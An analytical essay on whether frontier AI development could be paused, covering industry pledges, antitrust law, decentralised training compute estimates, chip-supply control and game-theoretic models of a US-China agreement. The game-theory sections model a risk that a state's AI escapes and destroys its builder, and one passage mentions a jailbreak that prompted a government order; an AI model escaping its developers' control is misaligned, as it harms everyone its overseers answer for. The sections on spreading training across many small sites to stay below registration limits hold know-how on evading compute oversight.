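On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI down, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) counts over 1,100 signatories, including chief scientists and co-founders, and describes the request as support for an international effort to pace development deliberately. Critics asked why an industry would petition Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

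The usual argument, which Mallows made in 2023, is that a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors while making the world little safer. The companies might therefore all keep going even if they would all prefer to slow down. For the same reason, Anthropic worded its promise in June carefully, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at the frontier verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches calls this a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

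Amodei's September essay proposed three steps for getting out of this position. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start cooperating on standards before Congress acted, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

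Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They endorsed different measures. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under his version, the laboratories would keep developing stronger models, which a global pause is supposed to stop.

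In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the competitors set the pace. Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The blogger thezvi favours stronger measures than Amodei does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praises the commitment to evaluators but says the companies have not delivered full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that safety reports and audits will restrain a company determined to game them.

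### Investors and antitrust law

Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave it shareholders who can sell whenever they expect slower growth. The prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But the shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's November essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't be read as approval, but investors plainly didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

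Investors reacted differently to the prospect of wider restrictions. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5 per cent in a day, Nvidia by 9.3 per cent and its competitor AMD by 17.3 per cent. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributes the fall to fears of closer scrutiny of data centres and slower expansion. A real pause would hurt these companies far more than any delay so far. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. This gives it some legal protection from its shareholders, but they can still sell their shares.

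If the companies overcame these pressures and agreed to pause together, American antitrust law might forbid the agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few types "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause could count as one because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

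The risk depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails:

- Each developer decides for itself under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, since there is no agreement, but nothing holds the developers to it.
- Developers promise each other to pause under stated conditions. Felstead thinks that a court might condemn this automatically.
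- Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- The law requires developers to test and pause. Obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem largely disappears.

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause dependable but also legally dangerous, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement exists. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI more leniently. But a company's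 lawyers also have to consider private lawsuits for triple damages, and state attorneys general whom a friendly federal government can't restrain.

Antitrust law is a good reason to doubt that AI companies can arrange a binding pause by themselves, but it would not prevent Congress from requiring one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

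Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Auditors who know a company from the inside could one day help verify a pause. But the accord doesn't oblige anyone to stop training, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Two months after signing, Amodei was asking for legislation because he thought nothing else would make every company comply.

### Objections to the argument from state power

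The government's legal power to stop AI companies hardly matters if rich companies decide what the government does. Amodei has said that trillions of dollars of capital line up against him when he proposes even slight restraint, and a bill that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June to pause construction of new data centres has not become law. But American governments have acted against rich industries before. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and in 1920 Prohibition closed the country's legal breweries and distilleries. The June order hit one of the most valuable private companies in the world as it was preparing to sell shares. These cases show that the government sometimes overrides rich companies, but not that it would override the whole AI industry, on which chipmakers, power companies and much of the stock market now depend.

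**Companies will move abroad.** Something like this happened when Chinese authorities shut down Bitcoin mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to almost nothing that summer, while the American share grew. By September, China had about a fifth of the world's mining again, much of it in secret. AI companies would find it harder to move, because a frontier data centre is much larger than most Bitcoin mines and needs fast connections among its chips. A government can also refuse export licences for the chips and the models, and close its market to a company that leaves. Staff can move more easily than equipment. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories to return to China. A country that paused alone could lose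 talent and business. In a global pause, a company that wanted to move would need a country that had stayed out and could supply the chips and electricity.

Courts might block an order to stop AI companies, as the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could try to extend that ruling to model weights. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, points out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, including strong encryption in the 1990s, generally failed. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so export-control orders are hard to challenge except on constitutional grounds. Courts are a serious obstacle to a president who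 acts without clear authority from Congress, but they would be a smaller obstacle to a clear statute that limits training runs.

**A government that wants the technology won't use its powers against it.** The events of 2026 support this objection best. The quarrel that led to the March designation began because Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for any lawful purpose. The government was punishing a company for holding its technology back. In June, officials let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before the general public. Officials trying to pause AI would have acted differently. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September appeal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The wish to stay ahead of China gives any American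 president a reason to think the same.

The objection concerns what governments want, and that can change. The administration promoted a hands-off policy on AI until the week it issued the June order, and one reported jailbreak was enough to make it act. A serious accident might have a larger effect, but officials might also respond by taking control of the most advanced models and continuing to develop them for the state.

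### Ability and will

The American government can stop American AI companies. It can cut off access to a model within hours under powers it already claims. A lasting ban on training would need a new statute, but Congress could aim it at a small number of companies with large, conspicuous data centres. Amodei's own proposals include a regulator who could block the release of a dangerous model, and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next. A law limiting training would need more votes than these measures, but it would not require a new kind of state power.

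The will to stop AI development is mostly absent. Companies have stopped by themselves for days or weeks, chiefly to repair their own security, and they ask for a law before they will do more. The public is more open to restrictions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that NDTV cites, 73 per cent of Americans said that technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and a majority in both parties supported stricter regulation. But supporting regulation isn't the same as supporting a pause, and the midterm result doesn't settle the matter either. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law against frontier training would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override his veto, unless he changes his mind.

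## Judging whether small or scattered laboratories could carry on

Small groups that pool their computers over the internet might be harder for governments to find than companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and some people expect these groups to carry on if the companies stop. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that a network of independent contributors is closing the gap in the AI race faster than either the United States or China. It cites two models, with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, that such networks trained outside any corporate data centre. If the claim is right, frontier development would continue even if governments shut every large data centre.

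### Running, modifying and training

The claim covers three activities that need very different amounts of equipment: running an existing model, modifying it, and training a new one.

Of the work a small laboratory might carry on, running a model takes the least computing power. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, that fits in the memory of consumer graphics cards. A global pause doesn't require governments to recall such models, because it leaves existing systems in use.

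Modifying a model means training it further on chosen examples or tasks. Nous Research made Hermes 4.3 by modifying Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and did all of this further training on a network of scattered computers. Hermes 4.3 nearly matched Nous Research's earlier model of twice the size, which is a useful gain but well short of the frontier.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, suits scattered computers particularly well because most of the machines only have to generate attempts at tasks, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to modify an existing 32-billion-parameter model in this way. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute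 as those updating the model. A pause that limited only pretraining would still allow this kind of training. How strong the resulting models could become would depend partly on how strong the published models were when the pause began.

Training a new frontier model takes by far the most compute and is what a pause most needs to prevent. "Decentralised" training can mean either a large company training one model across several of its own data centres or a community training one over the internet, a distinction made in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a corporate example with a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. Each site would use nearly as much electricity as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters, so a government could hardly overlook it. Only community training could put AI development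 outside a government's control.

### How scattered sites train one model

In a data centre, each chip works through part of a batch of text, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and shares the result with the other chips before the next batch. The chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

Home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits a second, are far too slow for training a large AI model across scattered computers in the ordinary way. Epoch AI calculates that if computers with such connections trained a model the size of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, a single exchange of updates would take about eight days. The run would need some 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

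Decentralised training gets around this by exchanging less data, less often. Each site starts with a full copy of the same model and trains it alone for many steps. It then sends the other sites the difference between its trained copy and the starting model. All the sites average these differences, apply the average, and continue from the same new model. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send by transmitting only the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits each, and saving the remainder to add to a later message.

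In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to train the 72-billion-parameter model that Fair Observer mentions. Compression made the updates sent between sites more than 146 times smaller. Each site trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were training about 94.5 per cent of the time.

Training across separate sites is still less efficient, because the copies of the model diverge and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that if this trend continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need six times as much compute as in a single data centre.

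Some groups split the model itself among many machines, so no machine has to hold all of it. This lets people join with a single graphics card, but the machines must pass intermediate results to each other at every step. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that his company, Macrocosmos, trained this way at about 65 per cent of the speed of machines in one place. Pluralis, which also splits models, did less well in a May 2026 run, in which its chips achieved 20.5 per cent of their theoretical speed, against about 40 per cent in a data centre. Slow connections therefore make decentralised training less efficient but no longer rule it out. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to limit the size of decentralised training any time soon.

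### The largest public runs

The compute in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The table applies this rule to figures from Lidin and colleagues, Cruz, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. The last column compares each run with one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Fraction of a 5 × 10^26 run |
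|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8 billion | 532 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 1/20,000 |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 1/760,000 |
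| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 | 1/100,000 |

Parameter count alone is a poor measure of what these projects achieved. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Macrocosmos trained it for only two days on 48 chips, to test the method. Covenant-72B used the most compute, about a thousandth of what a frontier model needed in 2025. It scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes it as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so may not be impartial, but the published test scores support his description.

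These networks are also less scattered than their supporters suggest. Each participant in the Covenant run had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres. Cruz, whose company competes with Covenant AI, puts the rent for eight of them at about $50 an hour and says that almost no one can join on those terms. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one update. They exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. Pluralis let people contribute home computers to its 8-billion-parameter run, but in May 2026 it was operating 92 per cent of the compute itself. A government that wanted to interrupt either run could have started with one well-known firm.

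The compute in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the compute in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the networks would need people to supply enough chips. The largest volunteer computing effort so far is Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, it could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a frontier run. Epoch AI therefore thinks decentralised training networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger, but that they are unlikely to reach frontier compute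 this decade.

The public runs of 2026 suggest that growth may have slowed. If the record had kept growing twentyfold a year, it would have risen from Covenant's 5 × 10^23 FLOP in March to about 2 × 10^24 by September, but the Pluralis run that month was about a hundred times smaller than Covenant's. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a trillion-parameter model in May. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a model with 10 billion parameters, which came out of a competition on the same network between June and August. Still, the field is small enough that the record rises unevenly, and one well-funded run could restore the trend.

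Covenant-72B does restrict how low a pause could set its cap on training compute. Governments that watched only large data centres could not enforce a cap of, say, 10^23 FLOP, because small groups have already passed it.

### How many chips a scattered frontier run would need

Suppose a scattered group wanted to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so the group would need about 145,000 chips. One draft treaty would make owners register their equipment at any site with more than 16 chips. To stay within that limit, the group would have to spread its chips across about 9,000 sites.

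This calculation understates the group's difficulty, because it assumes that scattering the chips doesn't slow training. At Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold slowdown for about that many sites, the same chips would need 600 days instead of 100. Renting 145,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $700 million for 100 days and more than $4 billion for 600. The group would also have to recruit thousands of site owners without any of them telling the authorities. A frontier training run by scattered small laboratories is therefore not a realistic threat with today's chips and methods.

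### How the numbers change over time

The same calculation will give smaller numbers in later years as training methods improve. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If it halves every eight months, the compute needed falls nearly threefold a year, and if it halves every five months, a little over fivefold.

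The next table shows how many of the same H100 chips a group would need to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, at three rates of improvement.

| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19,000 | 2,500 | 22 |
| Threefold | 600 | 3 | 8 |
| Sixfold | 19 | Fewer than 1 | 5 |

After five years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, a single site with 16 chips could do the work in about four months. If the chips also improved, the number of chips and the time needed would fall faster.

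The lower rows should be treated with caution. They extend a trend far beyond the measured years, and nobody knows how much more efficient training can become. Some improvements also save a larger share of the compute in big runs than in small ones, so a small group would benefit less from them. And matching a 2025 model wouldn't break a pause that began in 2026 or later, because the forbidden models would be more capable and need more compute.

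A pause would slow these gains. The measured trend comes from years in which companies spent billions of dollars on researchers and experiments, and a halt would end much of that work. Barnett thinks a halt would slow progress less than one might hope, because he believes small experiments and published papers produce most of the improvements. If he is right, most of the progress would continue even if the largest data centres closed. Others would point out that researchers often can't tell whether a method works at full size until a company tries it in a large run. No one has measured how much progress would continue after a halt to large training runs, but the rate makes a large difference. In the table, 16 chips would be enough after 22 years at the slowest rate and after eight years at the middle one.

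Efficiency gains matter little for a short pause. If efficiency triples each year, a group would still need about 16,000 chips after two years. A pause of ten years or more would depend on limiting research as well as chips, which is why the draft treaty also provides for checks on research.

### What control of the chip supply can achieve

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats the usual reasons for regulating AI through compute, which are that governments can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it, and that only a few companies supply it. It presents decentralised training as a direct challenge to this approach, because networks of small owners could replace the large data centres that governments can see.

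Scattered or hidden laboratories would still need new chips from the same sources as everyone else, because nobody can build a rival to ASML or TSMC in secret. If the governments that host these companies agreed, they could limit even the laboratories that inspectors never found, by halting the production of advanced chips or requiring a licence for every buyer.

Controlling production does not remove the chips that people already own. By Epoch AI's count, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 145,000 in the calculation above are less than 1 per cent of that stock. Large cloud companies hold most of the chips, and a government can order those companies to account for them, but smaller owners hold the rest and no country has a complete register. If production stopped, governments' task would get easier over time, because chips fail after years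 of heavy use. Too many people own ordinary gaming cards for any government to collect them, though each card is slower and has less memory than a data-centre chip.

Chips can also be smuggled. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is about as many as a frontier training run would need.

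Chip smuggling into China shows that export controls leak badly, but the conditions would differ in a global pause. Most of the buyers in China were businesses that could use the chips openly, because the Chinese government had no wish to enforce an American rule. If China had joined a pause, its own police would be looking for the chips. Smugglers also sell to many customers, so somebody would still have to bring enough chips together. The leaks would matter more as training came to need fewer chips, because no customs service can rule out a loss as small as 600.

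### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's ban on Bitcoin mining tested whether a strong state can suppress a kind of computing that anyone can do with a few machines. Bitcoin miners use computers to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever solves it first. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and within weeks provincial officials were closing mines and cutting off their electricity.

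The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at about 75 per cent in 2019 and 44 per cent in May 2021, before the collapse that summer. The network's total computing power fell by about half, which confirms that a great many machines did stop. But China's share was back at 22 per cent in September, and such a large industry can't have reappeared in a month. The centre concluded that some miners had probably never stopped and had disguised their location over the summer. Many others had moved, mostly to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the network regained its old size by the end of the year.

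The ban removed roughly half of China's share of world mining and left the rest, much of it hidden. This result understates how well a pause on AI would work, for two reasons. Mining machines work independently, so a miner who splits a thousand machines among a hundred buildings loses almost nothing, while a developer who splits a training run that way loses efficiency and has to keep the sites in constant contact. Miners could also move abroad and work legally, which a global pause would prevent unless some state stayed out.

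In another way, the comparison makes a pause look too easy. The Chinese government could tolerate a fifth of the world's mining continuing on its territory because it wanted to save electricity and limit financial risk. A pause might fail if one hidden group trained and published a single model above the limit. Governments would have to stop almost all such training runs, and China's campaign stopped a much smaller share of mining.

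### Human cloning and gene editing

Barnett lists the bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of human embryos among the few moratoriums that have lasted. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries banned human cloning over the following years, and no one has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Around 75 countries also prohibit heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit.

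One scientist is known to have broken the rule on gene editing. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. He had worked with a small team, and the authorities learned what he had done only when the news became public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

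The case supports both sides. The experiment went ahead in a country with a powerful police force and rules against it. But He's colleagues around the world condemned him, he went to prison, and no other scientist has announced a similar birth since. The ban still generally holds, with one known failure.

We shouldn't expect the same of AI. Few people want a clone, and most attempts to clone animals fail, so a scientist who defied the ban would risk a career for little. No government believes cloning would give it an advantage over its rivals, but the most capable AI models earn billions of dollars and interest every major army. Biologists widely objected to editing embryos on moral grounds before the laws were written, and AI researchers have no comparable objection to large training runs. He Jiankui's experiment directly affected three children, whereas people who want a pause fear that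 one forbidden model could endanger everyone.

AI is easier to control than gene editing in one respect. An embryologist can edit genes with equipment that thousands of ordinary laboratories own, but nobody can yet train a frontier model with equipment that common. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper.

### The police-state objection

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need a worldwide police state to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He infers from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability. In 2023 that much compute cost around $1 million. Governments could make compute, say, ten times more expensive by banning the production of better chips. But the price of compute has halved every two to three years since 1945, and if that continued despite the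 ban, the price would return to its old level in about a decade. Training methods would also keep improving. To stop that, governments would have to monitor researchers everywhere and suppress what most people consider free speech.

As an illustration, Barnett quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that officers can step in when someone does forbidden work. Barnett admits that his conclusion is uncertain. In the same essay, he gives a probability of 10 to 50 per cent that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end, so he doesn't claim that a long pause is impossible. He mainly argues that it would be bad.

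Training Covenant-72B took about half of his figure of 10^24 FLOP, and the model is far from human ability, so his argument depends on training methods that nobody has yet published. Such methods may exist, since the brain shows that intelligence doesn't need a data centre, but no one can say whether researchers are five years away from them or fifty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on building AI that is smarter than people. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that banning one more technology would add very little to the power of the state. Governments already regulate a great many activities and have banned chemical weapons, and nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. A ban that began today wouldn't need to intrude on ordinary people, because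 cutting-edge AI takes huge quantities of specialised chips and electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop if research into chips and algorithms continues, and they conclude that governments should stop that research too.

Both sides accept that enforcement would become intrusive if training became very cheap, but they disagree about whether governments can keep training expensive by tolerable means. Controls on chemical weapons are a poor guide, because inspectors can visit a factory and count its stocks but can't do the same for a training method, which is an idea that can be written down in a short paper.

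Nuclear secrecy is a closer comparison. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other people published similar information. The United States restricted a whole field of research for decades without becoming a police state, but it couldn't keep every secret. AI would be harder to restrict because its methods are already widely known and have many lawful uses.

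But a government could slow the field down without silencing every researcher. It could close the well-funded laboratories, stop paying for the forbidden work, and punish companies that used the results. Whether that would be enough depends on how much progress would continue without money or large computers. If efficiency still improved 1.5-fold a year, a forbidden run would need about 2,500 chips after ten years, and inspectors would be looking for organisations with tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. If it improved threefold a year, three chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to search private homes. One person who commented on Barnett's essay thought that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. In that case, a long pause would end when enforcing it meant searching homes, rather than lead to a police state.

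## Judging whether states would keep to an agreement

Police can close a hidden laboratory, but they can't stop an AI programme run by the government they answer to. The reply that any organisation can be governed therefore holds for companies but not for the most powerful states, because no authority stands above the United States or China. Both are permanent members of the UN Security Council and can veto any action it might take against them. International courts can rule against these states but can't make them obey. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void.

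The United States and China could together put heavy pressure on a smaller country that refused to pause, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips. Neither can force the other, so each would have to see keeping an agreement as better for itself than breaking it. Some international bodies already rely on such incentives. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no police. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier, which gives their governments a reason to improve.

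In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on her experience as a former chair of that body's risk group. She expects no trust between the two governments and thinks perfect verification is impossible. But she thinks an agreement could still work if cheating were likely enough to be detected, and the consequences serious enough, to make compliance the better choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to show how likely detection must be and how serious the consequences.

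### Three games

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each choose to pause or race. The tables below score each outcome, with the American score first and the Chinese score second. A higher score means the government likes the outcome better. The scores are invented, and at this stage only their order matters. In all three games, the worst result for either government is to pause while the other races.

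In a **stag hunt**, each government likes joint restraint best. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though any of them may leave to chase a hare.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each government prefers to keep to the pause if it expects the other to do so, but will race if it expects the other to race. With these scores, the United States does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that China will pause. Each government mainly needs reassurance that the other has really stopped.

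In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each government prefers joint restraint to a race, but would like best to race alone.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so the governments would need inspections and penalties that made cheating less attractive than pausing.

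In a **deadlock**, each government prefers an open race to a joint pause.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Better inspections wouldn't help here, because neither government wants the agreement. Somebody would first have to change what the governments want, perhaps by convincing them of the danger or offering something in return, such as better terms of trade.

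The two governments may also see the situation differently. If one sees a deadlock and the other sees a stag hunt, the first races and the second races in response. The sceptic in the online debate about feasibility sorted the players by the same three games. The sceptic put the US government in the deadlock group, but found Trump hard to predict and had no idea where China belonged.

We can tell the games apart by asking when a government would pause if it were certain that the other had stopped. In a deadlock, it would refuse even if inspectors would catch any cheating of its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would pause only if they would catch it. In a stag hunt, it would pause even if it could cheat without ever being caught.

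### When the game repeats

Governments choose repeatedly, and each can see what the other did and respond. This gives even a government in a prisoner's dilemma a reason to pause. Suppose each government pauses for as long as the other does, and races permanently once it discovers cheating. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now. If *w* is 0.9, the later benefit counts nine-tenths as much.

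Permanent restraint is then worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*). A government that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *w* is 0.5 or more. When *w* is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

Now suppose each round has a 50 per cent chance of ending play, after which nobody gains anything. The next round then counts for only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Restraint is worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so a state gains more by cheating. With a weight of 0.9, an agreement can survive only if the chance of play ending stays below about 44 per cent a round.

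A round in this model lasts from the moment one government cheats until the other finds out and responds. Quick detection can therefore sustain an agreement even when the future is very uncertain. If a government values next year's payoffs at 0.45 times this year's and its rival needs a year to detect cheating and respond, restraint fails. If the rival needs only a month, the weight from one round to the next is about 0.94, and restraint holds easily. A leader who expects to leave office soon may care less about later rounds than the country does, which makes an agreement more fragile.

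### If the winner might lose control

The example so far assumes that a government that cheats successfully only gains. But people who want a pause fear that nobody could control the resulting AI, including the country that built it. Suppose there is a probability *r* that the cheater's own AI destroys it, giving it a payoff of −10. Cheating alone is then worth 5(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 5 − 15*r*, compared with 3 for joint restraint. Once *r* exceeds 2/15, or about 13 per cent, cheating alone is worth less than joint restraint even if the governments play only once, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

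A smaller risk of destruction is enough to sustain restraint when the game repeats. In the example where restraint narrowly failed at a weight of 0.45, it would hold if the round of cheating carried a 2.3 per cent risk of destruction.

These thresholds depend heavily on how much a government thinks it could win and lose. The next table again covers a game played once and keeps the payoff for joint restraint at 3.

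| Value of winning | Cost of destruction | Risk above which cheating doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 100 | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 100 | 49% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

A government that expects to gain lasting control of the world, and thinks it could bear losing control of its AI, will cheat even if that loss is very likely. A government that expects to lose everything if its AI escapes may hold back even if the risk is 9 per cent. The choice depends only on what the leaders believe, so a real danger won't deter them if they don't believe in it.

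### The argument that no rational state can pause

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses game theory to argue that a pause would require four things and that all four are missing: a game that continues indefinitely, compliance that others can verify, a rational case for pausing, and uncertainty that favours caution.

The first argument starts from the folk theorem, a group of results showing that players can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future. The writer thinks this explains why the nuclear powers avoided war. But the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could end if a country passed a threshold beyond which its AI improved so fast that the others gave up. In a footnote, the writer claims that cooperation requires a positive probability that the game lasts forever. If the chance of someone crossing the threshold never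 shrinks towards zero, the game is certain to end eventually, so the condition fails.

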